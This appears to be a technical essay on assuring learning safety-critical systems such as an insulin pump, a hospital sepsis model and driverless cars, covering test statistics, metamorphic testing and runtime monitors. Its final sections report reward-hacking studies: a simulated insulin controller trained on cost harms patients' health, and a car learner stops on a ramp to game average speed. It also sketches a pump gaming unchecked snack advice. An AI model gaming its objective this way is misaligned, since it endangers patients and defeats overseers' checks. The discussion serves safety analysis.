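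COVID-19 had brought the hospital many patients with fevers but no bacterial sepsis, and the hospital's clinical AI committee recognised that the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis had changed. The hospital acted within about three to seven weeks of Michigan's first confirmed cases, which were announced on 10 March. In a later study of 24 US hospitals, Wong and colleagues found that daily alerts from the same model rose by 43% around the start of the pandemic while the number of patients fell by 35%, so alerts per patient roughly doubled.

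The hospital had several advantages. False alerts interrupt doctors and nurses, so staff notice them. It already had a committee to consider the problem. Switching off the model left patients with ordinary care, whereas switching off an insulin pump can itself be dangerous.

The same model also failed in a way that was harder to notice. In a separate study published in June 2021, Wong and colleagues examined Michigan patients from December 2018 to October 2019 and found that the model had missed about two-thirds of those with sepsis. A missed case produces no alert for anyone to complain about, and measuring the problem took researchers with access to the records.

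### Objections to relying on evidence from use

The most obvious objection is that evidence from use arrives after people have been exposed to the danger. For example, the sepsis model missed cases in real patients. Defenders can reply that products will have unforeseen faults anyway, and that monitoring lets a manufacturer learn from the first few failures instead of the first hundred. Manufacturers can also use near misses and shadow mode to learn before anyone is injured. This reply is convincing only if the evidence before release was sufficient, as Rushby intended. A manufacturer that released a poorly tested pump because it planned to monitor it would be experimenting on the people wearing it.

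Engineers also learn little about rare events from operating evidence. Wang and colleagues note that seeing no events in a small sample doesn't mean the true rate is zero. In the photographs Herd and colleagues used, a truck on a foggy night appeared once, and the detector missed it. Their method marks that situation as highly uncertain, so engineers know to test it, but the method doesn't flag situations that nobody thought to define.

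Companies and users may also fail to report what happens. A pump wearer who wakes up shaking at 3 a.m. may drink some juice, go back to sleep and tell nobody. The pump can largely solve this problem by reporting the low reading automatically, but only if the sensor was right. Companies can have stronger reasons not to report. In October 2023, a Cruise driverless taxi in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of a report to the federal road safety regulator, and in 2024 it admitted filing a false report. The new UN rules require recorded data and audits, which should make such omissions harder to hide, although someone still has to request the data.

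Finally, an indicator is useful only if someone has the authority to act on it. California's regulator suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks after the crash. The pump's manufacturer has the data but loses money if it stops sales, while a doctor can act quickly but sees only a few wearers. Wang and colleagues want the safety case to cover incident reporting and the authority to return to an earlier version. The pump's safety case should also state what happens to wearers when automatic dosing is turned off, because turning it off on 10,000 pumps at midnight could hurt more people than the fault would.

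## How much can tests before release show?

If a pump runs for 1,000 hours without a dangerous failure, its manufacturer can put an upper limit on the failure rate. For a fixed system, the calculation takes one line. The limit is far too weak for the strictest safety targets, and a pump that learns doesn't even satisfy the assumptions behind it. (All figures for the pump remain illustrative.)

### The rule of three

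Write *λ* for the number of dangerous failures per hour, and assume that it stays constant. The chance of getting through *n* hours without a failure is then e^(−*λn*). The usual 95% limit is the rate at which a failure-free run would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−*λn*) = 0.05, so *λ* = 2.996/*n*, or about 3/*n*.

When a test produces no failures, statisticians can estimate an upper limit on the failure rate by dividing three by the number of hours tested, which they call the rule of three. A thousand failure-free hours give a limit of 0.003 failures per hour. If the true rate were higher, at least 95% of tests that long would produce a failure.

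The required test time is therefore three divided by the target rate. Aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ per hour for a catastrophic failure requires about 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years for a single unit. The pump's yardstick of 10⁻⁷ per hour requires 30 million hours. A six-month trial with 300 wearers provides 1.3 million hours, which supports a claim of about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Reaching the yardstick with the same 300 people would take more than 11 years.

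One failure during the test raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and a second raises it to 6.3/*n*. If engineers repair the fault, they have a new version and strictly must start counting again from zero.

### Two papers from 1993

The two classic statements of this problem appeared in 1993. In one, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long flight software that met its reliability target would run before failing. Their target was a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing, and even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

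Butler and Finelli also considered shortcuts, such as repairing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98% of inputs after one repair and on fewer than 0.08% after six. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of these faults would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

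Another shortcut is to have three separately written programs vote on each output. Say each program fails once in 10,000 hours. If they failed independently, two would fail together about three times in 100 million hours. But if they failed together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would probably not reveal it. Engineers who assumed independence would then claim a failure rate more than 300 times too low. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independent programs would have.

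Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by working out what an observer should believe. They imagined an observer with no prior opinion about the software who sees it run for *t*₀ hours without a failure. For this observer, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without one is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

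When *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify 50% confidence that the next thousand will also be free of failure. The same confidence about the next billion hours requires a billion hours without failure.

The observer can do better by starting with a strong belief in the software, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anyone could usually justify such a belief. Even a good record by the developers adds little. If their method has produced ten sufficiently reliable products in ten attempts, and the observer had no earlier opinion of the method, the chance that the eleventh will also be reliable enough is 11/12, which leaves an 8% chance that it won't be.

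The target is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that at 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many systems that could fail.

Testing can still support more modest claims. Littlewood and Strigini mention British nuclear guidelines that let nobody assume safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, about 30,000 failure-free demands would support that figure. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4, but according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard acknowledges that ultra-high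 reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test much faster than real time, and the pump's software may qualify. It chooses 12 doses an hour. If a computer can simulate each choice in a tenth of a second, it can simulate an hour of use in 1.2 seconds, and 100 such computers could simulate 30 million hours in about four days. This wouldn't work for the motor, and someone would have to check that the simulated wearers resembled real ones. Butler and Finelli also point out that checking an answer can take longer than producing it.

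### Driverless cars and 275 million miles

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same statistics to automated cars, with miles in place of hours. American drivers in 2013 had 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show various things about their own rates:

| What the cars must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
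|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Their own rate to within 20%, if it equals human drivers' | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| Rate below human drivers', if it is really 20% lower (80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

"Driving to Safety" calculates how long a fleet of 100 self-driving cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need to test its death rate with 95% confidence. It would take 12.5 years without a death to show that the rate was no higher than human drivers', 400 years to estimate the rate to within 20%, and about 500 years to show that it was 20% lower than human drivers'. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't establish safety before release by test driving alone.

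A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But a fleet of that size is much more like a product in service than a test before release.

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. That is close to 275 million miles, the shortest of the three distances for deaths. But Waymo counts deaths and serious injuries together, so its figures don't show whether the cars have passed the first test in the table, which requires no deaths. The company has also kept changing its software. Its total grew by about 50 million miles between March and June,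 and at that pace a single unchanged version would take about 17 months to cover the distance.

The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Up to March, Waymo reported 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, against 0.23 for human drivers on comparable streets. Over 220.6 million miles, its figures imply about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 50, a difference too large to plausibly be chance. Kalra and Paddock estimated that a test would need billions of miles partly because deaths are rarer and partly because they assumed an improvement of only 20%.

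An unfair comparison could explain some of Waymo's apparent safety advantage over human drivers. Waymo adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive, but not for the time of day. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have also pointed to the cars' restriction to urban roads mapped in advance. On the other hand, Waymo doesn't correct the human figures for serious crashes that nobody reported to the police, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are. The comparison uses the company's own figures, although it has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals. The figures are good evidence about the versions that drove those miles, as a group. But most of that evidence came from carrying passengers, so it supports Kalra and Paddock's view of what developers can show before release.

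### What the calculation assumes

The rule of three requires a constant failure rate, so all the hours counted must come from a system that stays the same. Butler and Finelli note that a changing rate makes the problem harder. For each point in the system's operation that mattered, engineers would have to put it into a state it might have reached by then and test it separately. The learning pump would need a separate test for every day of its working life.

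The tests also have to represent real use. For example, if the pump fails only during evening exercise, and exercise makes up 1% of real use but 0.1% of the test, the calculated limit will be ten times too low. Littlewood and Strigini warned that engineers had no way to predict software's reliability in one environment from tests in another. Fixed pumps have this problem too, but a learning pump's parameters also depend on the test data, so unrealistic data will give it parameters that no wearer's pump will ever have.

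Finally, the test oracle has to detect every failure. If it detects only a share *q* of them, the observed rate is *qλ*, and the limit on the true rate rises to 3/(*qn*). An oracle that misses half the failures therefore doubles the necessary test time. However long the test lasts, an oracle that checks doses against the sensor's readings can't detect a wrong dose caused by a wearer sleeping on the sensor. A rule such as "no insulin below 70" stays valid as the system learns, but a list of correct doses for one wearer goes out of date when the wearer's needs change.

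### Two pumps that pass the same tests

Suppose two designs, A and B, leave the factory with the same dosing model and parameters, so they give the same dose for every possible input. Both can raise background insulin by up to 3% a night if the wearer's glucose tends to rise. Only design A has code that stops the total increase at 20%.

The wearer eats a snack every evening without entering it. Both pumps respond to the rising glucose by delivering more background insulin. A raises its rate from 0.8 units an hour to 0.96 and no higher, while B reaches 1.44 after 20 nights. The wearer then gives up the snack. If each surplus unit lowers glucose by 60 mg/dL, ignoring delays, glucose falls by about 10 mg/dL an hour with A and 38 with B. From a reading of 150, it would reach 70 in about eight hours with A and about two with B. B stops delivering insulin at 70, but the insulin already in the body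 continues to lower glucose.

Tests of the released dosing model can't distinguish A from B. Write the dose as *f*(*x*, *w*) again, with inputs *x* and parameters *w*, and the nightly update as

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*w*ₜ, *d*ₜ),

where *d*ₜ is the day's record. A and B have the same *f* and the same starting parameters *w*₀, and differ only in *U*. The tests examine *f*(*x*, *w*₀), so both designs get the same result every time. A regulator who relies only on these tests must either approve B along with A or reject A along with B.

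This limit is different from the usual incompleteness of testing. With a fixed system, each additional representative hour without a failure lowers the upper bound on the failure rate. With A and B, engineers could test every possible input to the released model, and so know every dose on day one, without learning anything about how the doses will differ on day 20.

The failure rate of design B also depends on what its wearers do after they buy it, such as having unrecorded snacks.

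### A new version every week

The manufacturer might instead put the same new version on every pump each week. With 1,000 pumps, each version runs for a total of 168,000 hours. If no pump fails dangerously in that time, the limit is 3/168,000, or about 1.8 in 100,000 per hour. This is about 180 times the yardstick, and just too high for the least demanding band for continuous operation in IEC 61508. At that rate, the 1,000 pumps would have about 156 dangerous failures a year.

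| Arrangement | Failure-free hours per version | 95% limit per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One pump, new model every night | 24 | 0.125 |
| 1,000 pumps, new version every week | 168,000 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10,000 pumps, new version every week | 1.68 million | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 pumps, one version for a year | 87.6 million | 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ |

Every row in the table except the first is based on hours in service, so the manufacturer couldn't have had the evidence for the strongest limit before release.

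After 52 failure-free weeks, the 1,000 pumps have run for 8.7 million hours. This gives a limit of 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ on the average failure rate of the 52 versions, but individual versions could be worse. The result would be equally compatible with 51 perfect versions and one with a rate of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. The limit also doesn't apply to version 53, unless the manufacturer can justify assuming that the new version is no worse than the others.

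Littlewood and Strigini considered the assumption that when engineers improve a product in small steps, each change makes it more reliable. This can be reasonable for simple machinery, where strengthening a part usually strengthens the whole. But they cite evidence that some large programs eventually reach a point where a repair is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

### Testing the learning process on simulated lives

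Engineers can distinguish A from B by running the update rule through simulated years of use, each with a different wearer. If one simulated wearer in 200 stops eating a snack they never recorded, 600 simulated years have a 95% chance of including at least one such wearer.

The rule of three also works with simulated years in place of hours. If *N* independent simulated years pass without a dangerous failure, the limit on the chance of a dangerous failure in a year is 3/*N*. At a tenth of a second per dose, 100 computers could simulate 10,000 years in about 12 days. The limit would be 3 in 10,000 per year, or about 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is below the yardstick. Because each test is a whole year of learning, the failure rate can change from night to night without invalidating the calculation.

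In return, the engineers have to assume that the simulated years come from the same distribution as the real ones, including the effect of each dose on later data. Littlewood and Strigini describe a cautious way to allow for a false assumption, which is to count the system as failing whenever the assumption doesn't hold. If 1% of real years include something the simulator leaves out, such as a course of steroids, the limit becomes

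0.0003 + 0.01 = 0.0103 per year.

Simulating a million years would reduce the first number to 0.000003 but leave the second at 1%. The 1% is too pessimistic, because most wearers who take steroids would probably come to no harm, but the engineers can't estimate how pessimistic without adding steroids to the simulator. After the first few hundred failure-free years, they would therefore learn more by looking for events the simulator leaves out than by running more simulations.

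### Proofs that cover every model the pump could reach

Sometimes engineers can prove a property of every model the update rule could ever produce. Let *w* be the insulin given for each 10 grams of carbohydrate. Every night the pump estimates the value *m* that would have suited the day's record, and separate code moves any estimate outside the range 0.8 to 1.2 to the nearer end. The pump then sets

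*w*ₜ₊₁ = 0.9*w*ₜ + 0.1*m*ₜ.

If tonight's *w* is between 0.8 and 1.2, tomorrow's will be too, because tomorrow's *w* is a weighted average of two numbers in that range. The pump starts at 1.0, so *w* always stays in the range, whatever the records contain, including false meals and bad sensor readings. Engineers can then show that every *w* in the range gives an acceptable dose, which covers the models of both day 200 and day 2,000. A similar argument works for background insulin in design A but not in design B.

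The proof doesn't depend on how likely each record is, which is a major advantage over simulation. But it limits only doses, and the wearer needs safe glucose levels. For a meal of 60 grams, the range allows between 4.8 and 7.2 units. If the wearer needs 4.8 units and gets 7.2, and each unit lowers glucose by 60 mg/dL, the surplus could lower it by 144 mg/dL. As with the monitor's limit, a range wide enough for useful learning may be too wide to prevent harm. Any claim about glucose also needs an assumption about how strongly the wearer will respond to insulin in future.

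Control theorists have proved stronger results that include the response of the system under control. In a standard textbook case, *x* is the distance from the target, and it changes at the rate d*x*/d*t* = *ax* + *u*, where *a* is an unknown constant and *u* is the controller's action. The controller pushes back with *u* = −*kx*, and increases *k* for as long as the error lasts, according to d*k*/d*t* = *x*². To show that this learning is stable, define

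*V* = ½*x*² + ½(*k* − *a* − 1)².

Substituting the two equations gives

d*V*/d*t* = (*a* − *k*)*x*² + (*k* − *a* − 1)*x*² = −*x*².

So *V* can never increase. The error and *k* therefore stay bounded for any value of *a*, even if the controller never determines that value.

This proof assumes exact measurements and an immediate response. With a noisy sensor, the measured error never settles at zero, so *k* keeps increasing. With a delay, a large *k* makes the controller overcorrect and oscillate. An insulin pump has both noise and delay, so the engineers would need either a harder proof with more assumptions or a fixed upper limit on *k*.

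Littlewood and Strigini objected to relying on proofs because proofs can contain mistakes, and because they apply to a mathematical description of the product and its surroundings, which may differ from the real thing. They thought proofs might one day give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but did not yet do so for any. Engineers have since produced machine-checked proofs for a compiler and the core of an operating system, so the first objection is weaker than it was in 1993, but the second is just as strong for a device attached to a human body.

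### Prior belief, and a replacement thought to be better

A proof or a careful design process gives an assessor some reason to trust a pump before testing starts. Conservative Bayesian inference, developed by Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood and others, combines that trust with the test results. The assessor states only one or two beliefs they can defend. The calculation uses the most pessimistic set of beliefs consistent with those, so the assessor doesn't have to invent a full range of probabilities.

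Say an assessor is 90% sure that the pump has no fault that could cause a dangerous failure, and has no opinion about its failure rate if it does have one. After *t* failure-free hours, the expected failure rate is

0.1*λ*e^(−*λt*) / (0.9 + 0.1e^(−*λt*)),

where *λ* is the unknown rate of a faulty pump. If *λ* were very high, the test would almost certainly have revealed it. If it were very low, it would do little harm. The worst value is in between, close to 1/*t*, and gives an expected rate of about 0.039/*t*. The table shows the result for the 168,000 hours of one weekly version.

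| Belief, before testing, that the pump has no dangerous fault | Worst expected failure rate per hour afterwards |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 90% | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 99% | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ |

These are expected rates, so they aren't directly comparable with the 95% limits above. Raising the initial belief from 50% to 99% improves the result by a factor of about 75, while ten times as much testing improves it only by a factor of ten. The safety claim therefore depends heavily on whether the assessor can justify that belief, as Littlewood and Strigini had warned.

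In a 2020 paper on replacing software-based systems, Littlewood and colleagues found that an assessor can't safely use their beliefs about the old system as the starting point for judging the new one, even if they are certain the new one is better. Doing so can make the new system look more reliable than the evidence justifies. This matters for systems with weekly updates, because carrying trust over from one version to the next would otherwise save a lot of testing.

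For example, suppose the old version was equally likely to have a failure rate of 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁷ per hour. The update reduces the higher rate to 10⁻⁵ and doesn't affect the lower one, so the new version is certainly no worse. It then runs for 10,000 hours without a failure. An assessor who starts from the old rates will almost rule out 10⁻³, because a pump with that rate would be expected to fail ten times, and will arrive at an expected rate of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. But the update made the bad version harder to detect, because a pump with a rate of 10⁻⁵ had a 90% chance of passing the same test. An assessor who starts from the correct rates will arrive at an expected rate of 4.8 × 10⁻⁶, about 33 times higher.

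Conservative Bayesian inference also assumes that future use will resemble the test and that the pump will stay the same. If the pump learns every night, an assessor would need a belief about all the models it might reach, and the record of earlier models can't justify that belief. A proof about every reachable model could justify it, and the 90% would then be the assessor's confidence that the proof is correct and that its assumptions about the wearer will hold.

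## Can the required behaviour be written down?

Tests, monitors and change plans all need a stated requirement to compare the system's behaviour with. For some behaviour this is easy. "The pump delivers at most 3 units of insulin in any hour" concerns a number that the pump records, so a machine can check it. (The pump's figures remain illustrative.)

The requirement that a driverless car "detect every pedestrian" is easy to state in English. But a camera image is a list of several million numbers, and nobody has a formula for determining from those numbers whether the image shows a person. If engineers had one, they wouldn't need to train a network to do the job.

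### The oracle problem

Testers face the "oracle problem" when they have no test oracle, or only one that requires too many resources to use. *Gimitest* (2026), which presents a tool for testing systems trained by reinforcement learning, traces the problem to a 1982 paper by Elaine Weyuker.

People can act as the oracle for a pedestrian detector by marking everyone they see in each photograph. This is slow, and impossible while the car is driving. For the pump, even a specialist often can't tell which dose was right. Engineers therefore often check a weaker property than the correctness of each answer.

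### Checking how the output changes

In metamorphic testing, a tester runs a program twice, changes the input in a known way between the runs, and checks that the two outputs are related as they should be. T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed the method in 1998. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) illustrates it with squaring, where a number and its negative must give the same result. If a program returns 50 for 7 and 48 for −7, the tester can tell that it has a fault without knowing that the correct answer is 49. The expected relationship is called a metamorphic relation, and a single relation can serve as the oracle for millions of automatically generated tests.

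A relation for the pump might be that if every glucose reading rises by 10 mg/dL and nothing else changes, the dose must not fall. Engineers could test this on 10,000 recorded nights, then raise the readings by another 10 and compare again. The check still works on day 200, because it compares doses from the same model and needs no list of correct ones.

The method has found serious faults in driving software. *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases for Autonomous Driving* (2024) cites an experiment in which Zhou and Sun tested obstacle detection in Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. They used 1,000 scenes recorded with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Each scene normally contained more than 100,000 measured points. They then added a few random points outside the area where the car could drive. These extra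 points should not make any obstacle on the road disappear.

| Random points added | Scenes in which the software then found fewer obstacles |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7% |
| 100 | 12.1% |
| 1,000 | 33.5% |

In one scene, the software stopped detecting a pedestrian after Zhou and Sun added only ten points. The percentages may understate the problem, because they compared only the number of obstacles reported. If the software missed a pedestrian but reported a non-existent car, the count stayed the same.

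A broken relation shows that at least one of the two outputs is wrong, but not which. Passing the test proves little by itself, because a detector that never found anybody would pass Zhou and Sun's test on every scene.

The relation itself can also be wrong, even when a machine can easily check it. Many people need more insulin around dawn than at other times. A good dosing model would therefore fail a test that requires the doses to shift by six hours, and otherwise stay the same, when a day's record shifts by six hours. *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (2026) proposes screening relations for this kind of mistake before anyone uses them as tests.

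Engineers also have to decide how large a deviation must be to count as a fault. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) ignores small deviations and recommends that domain experts set the threshold. For the pump, a doctor would have to decide whether a dose that falls by 0.01 units when glucose rises is a fault or harmless rounding. So metamorphic testing reduces but doesn't remove the need for expert judgement about right answers. *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search* points out that metamorphic relations can be useful without being complete, though good ones are hard to design for traffic that keeps changing.

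### Success rates for named situations

Engineers can also specify how often a detector may make mistakes in each situation. *Using Quality Attribute Scenarios for ML Model Test Case Generation* (2024) recommends writing requirements for learned models as scenarios, so that they are unambiguous and testable. It notes that data scientists are usually not trained to do this.

The object detector that Herd and colleagues tested found only 58% of people in rain at night. If the requirement were to find at least 60% of people, which is far too low for a real car, the detector would pass when judged on all their photographs together but fail if the requirement applied to each situation separately.

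Even the result for rain at night is uncertain, because with 375 people in those photographs, the detector's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 63%. The requirement must therefore also specify how sure the engineers have to be. By the rule of three, to show with 95% confidence that a detector finds at least 99% of people in some situation, they would have to test it on about 300 people in that situation without a miss.

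This approach leaves the definition of a pedestrian to whoever labels the photographs. If the labellers skipped people in wheelchairs, a detector could miss every one of them and still meet its requirement.

Motta (2025), in *BDD4ML*, a master's dissertation at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro, applies Given-When-Then scenarios to such requirements. The scenario names a trained model, a file of test data and a result the model must reach. Motta wanted people without technical training to understand these results, so most of the clauses describe a measure instead of naming it. A clause for a pedestrian detector might be:

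```
Then the model correctly classifies real positives of class pedestrian 95 percent of the time
```

The wording "real positives" sets the detector's recall, the share of actual pedestrians it finds, and so limits how many people it misses. Changing one word, to "predicted positives", sets its precision instead, the share of reported pedestrians who are really there, and so limits false alarms. Motta acknowledges that other wordings might have been clearer and that the study didn't compare any.

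Writing "all classes" instead of "class pedestrian" can also hide a danger, because BDD4ML then weights each class equally by default. A detector that found 99% of cars, 97% of cyclists and 59% of pedestrians would average 85% and pass an 80% requirement.

Thirteen graduate students tried the BDD4ML framework on an industrial model that estimates carbon emissions from shipments for an oil and gas company. Twelve completed the first task, in which the model predicted a number, but only eight completed the second, in which it predicted a category. On average, 85% agreed that the framework was useful, 77% agreed that it was easy to use, and 77% intended to use it. Students who completed both tasks tended to know more about machine learning, but their knowledge of behaviour-driven development made no significant difference.

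Three practitioners who had built the emissions model also discussed the framework and thought it could help with monitoring and with agreeing on requirements. But Motta did not compare BDD4ML with another method or measure how many faulty models the framework caught. The results suggest that people can write performance requirements in this form after a short introduction, but they are not evidence that using the framework makes models safer.

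### Limits on the whole system

The manufacturer can set limits on the wearer's glucose instead of defining a right dose. In *Design and Validation of an Open-Source Closed-Loop Testbed for Artificial Pancreas Systems*, Zhou and Ren (2022) connected two existing dosing programs to simulated patients. The programs kept glucose in a safe region for an average of 93.49% and 79.46% of the time, compared with 66.18% for real patients in a six-month clinical trial.

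Both programs would meet a requirement of 70%, and nobody would have to judge individual doses to check this. But simulated patients may be easier to treat than real ones, so the gap between the programs' results and the trial's isn't good evidence that the programs would do better in practice. Even 93.49% leaves an average of 94 minutes a day outside the safe region. If those minutes included half an hour below 54 while the wearer slept, the pump could meet the requirement and still be dangerous, so the manufacturer would need a separate limit on severe lows.

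"Never hit a person" is a limit on the whole system, and anyone at the scene can tell if a car has broken it. But the car needs a limit it can check before a collision. "Never drive too fast to stop within the clear road ahead" is better, although the car's perception software has to identify which road is clear. Engineers could make that easier by treating every solid object as an obstacle, so the software needn't recognise people. The car would then brake for plastic bags, and a driver behind might run into it.

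### Which requirements a monitor can ever decide

Some requirements are clear, but no monitor can decide them because a monitor has only the record so far. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime verification for LTL and TLTL*, therefore use three verdicts. The verdict is true if every possible continuation of the record satisfies the requirement, false if every continuation violates it, and undecided otherwise.

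| Requirement | Verdicts a finite record can give |
|---|---|
| The pump never delivers insulin below 70 | False or undecided |
| The wearer eventually completes the training | True or undecided |
| The wearer calibrates the sensor infinitely often | Undecided only |
| The wearer eventually answers every alarm | Undecided only |
| The wearer answers every alarm within ten minutes | False or undecided |

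"Never X" is a safety property. One violation, such as a dose at a reading of 65, refutes it, but no number of safe nights can confirm it. "Eventually X" is a co-safety property. One occurrence of X confirms it, but waiting can't refute it because X could still happen later. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) explains that "X happens infinitely often" is neither.

*The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) shows that requirements of the form "the wearer answers every alarm" always get the undecided verdict, although this one looks much more practical. A wearer who has ignored an alarm for a week may still answer it tomorrow, and one who has answered every alarm so far may ignore the next one for ever. *Efficient Monitoring of Timed Properties* (2022) makes the same point about responses without a time limit. Adding "within ten minutes" solves the problem, because once ten minutes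 have passed, it is clear whether the wearer answered in time.

The success rates from the previous examples have the same weakness if engineers state them as long-run averages. A detector that has missed half of all pedestrians for a year could still average 95% over an unlimited future. A record can refute a requirement to detect at least 95 of every 100 consecutive pedestrians, because each check covers a fixed number of pedestrians, but only if someone can establish how many pedestrians there were.

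The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) define a requirement as monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, further events could still lead to a verdict of true or false. This includes all safety and co-safety properties and some others, such as "either glucose never falls below 54, or a doctor eventually reviews the record". A review at any time would confirm that this requirement is met, but a monitor could wait for ever without reaching a verdict. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* compares several competing definitions of "monitorable", so a manufacturer that claims a requirement is monitorable should also specify which verdicts are possible.

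A pump lasts only a few years, so its complete record would eventually show whether it had met each of these requirements. But a result that arrives only when the wearer discards the pump is too late to help them.

### Hazards that no sensor measures

A monitor can also fail because the requirement concerns a quantity it can't observe. Low glucose is more dangerous when a lot of insulin from earlier doses is still active in the body, but the pump has no sensor for active insulin. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2021) describes how the control software estimates it.

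Suppose the pump assumes that a dose wears off evenly over *T* hours. If it delivered *D* units *t* hours ago, the amount still active is

*D*(1 − *t*/*T*).

Suppose a wearer received 4 units of insulin three hours ago, and the sensor now reads 150. The pump uses *T* = 4, so it estimates that 1 unit is still active. In this wearer, insulin actually lasts six hours, so 2 units are still active. If each unit lowers glucose by 60 and no food is still being absorbed, the pump predicts a fall to 90, but glucose will actually fall to 30.

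The requirement "active insulin must never be enough to take glucose below 70" is a simple formula that correctly describes the danger. The monitor still finds no violation because it applies the formula to an estimate of active insulin. That estimate would also be wrong if the tubing leaked, or if the wearer took extra insulin with a pen without recording it in the pump.

Engineers could write the requirement using quantities the pump records, for example "no more than 5 units in any four hours". A machine can check this rule exactly, but a fixed cap only approximates the danger. Engineers could also use the longest plausible value of *T* for everyone, but many wearers would then get too little insulin.

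### Meeting the letter of an objective

Even a requirement that suits the system on the day of release may stop being right as the system learns, because the people who wrote it had certain kinds of behaviour in mind and the system may find others. One such case has been documented in a simulation of the pump's task.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) used reinforcement learning to train a controller to give insulin to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The reward prioritised saving money, and they measured the patients' health separately. Under an ordinary baseline controller, the reward and the patients' health tended to rise and fall together, so the reward might have seemed a reasonable proxy for health.

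| Controller | Health score, in thousands (closer to zero is better) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −72.6 |
| Trained on cost | −599.0 |
| Trained on health | −43.4 |

The controller trained on cost did what its reward specified, but its health score was about eight times worse than the baseline's, a failure researchers call reward hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the same result as a policy that minimises financial cost but not the patient's health risk.

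Laidlaw and colleagues then tried to prevent it by penalising the controller for departing from the baseline. Penalising differences from the baseline's doses did not improve on the baseline's health score. Penalising differences in the resulting combinations of glucose levels and doses gave a score of −47.6, close to the score from training on health itself. Giving slightly less insulin at every step can eventually take glucose far outside the healthy range. A change control plan that only kept each of the pump's doses close to a tested version's dose would have the same weakness. The manufacturer would also need to limit how far glucose levels could move from those in the tests.

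An earlier study suggests that further learning can make the problem worse. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested nine flawed objectives, and five led to worse results on the intended goal. In one simulation, a learner controlled a car joining a highway. The intended goal was short journeys for everyone, but the stated one was a high average speed. Small networks merged the car into the traffic, but larger ones stopped it on the ramp, so the many cars on the highway never had to slow down for it. This raised the average speed, but the stopped car made no progress. The change in behaviour was abrupt, so engineers could not have predicted it from the trend among smaller networks.

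Pan and colleagues also trained a learner for different lengths of time on a video game. At first, the stated and intended scores improved together, but with more training the intended score got worse. Although this is only a game, the result is worrying for systems that learn in service, because tests before release might cover only the period when both scores are improving.

The two studies also disagree about what a glucose controller is for. Pan and colleagues treated health as the stated objective and low cost as the intended one, with a patient in mind who can't afford the safest treatment. Laidlaw and colleagues did the reverse, treating health as the intended objective. The people involved have to agree on what they intend before a specification can match it.

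The pump's nightly adjustment gives it much less freedom than these learners have, and its requirements are checks rather than rewards, but it could still find behaviour that no check covers. If the pump can also advise its wearer to eat a snack, the model may learn that generous insulin followed by a snack keeps glucose in range for more of the day. Every check passes, because no dose exceeds its limit and glucose stays above 70. But if the wearer sleeps through the advice one night, glucose could fall below 70. The developers set no limit on how often the pump may depend on a snack, because the version they tested hardly ever did.

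### Are a few limits enough?

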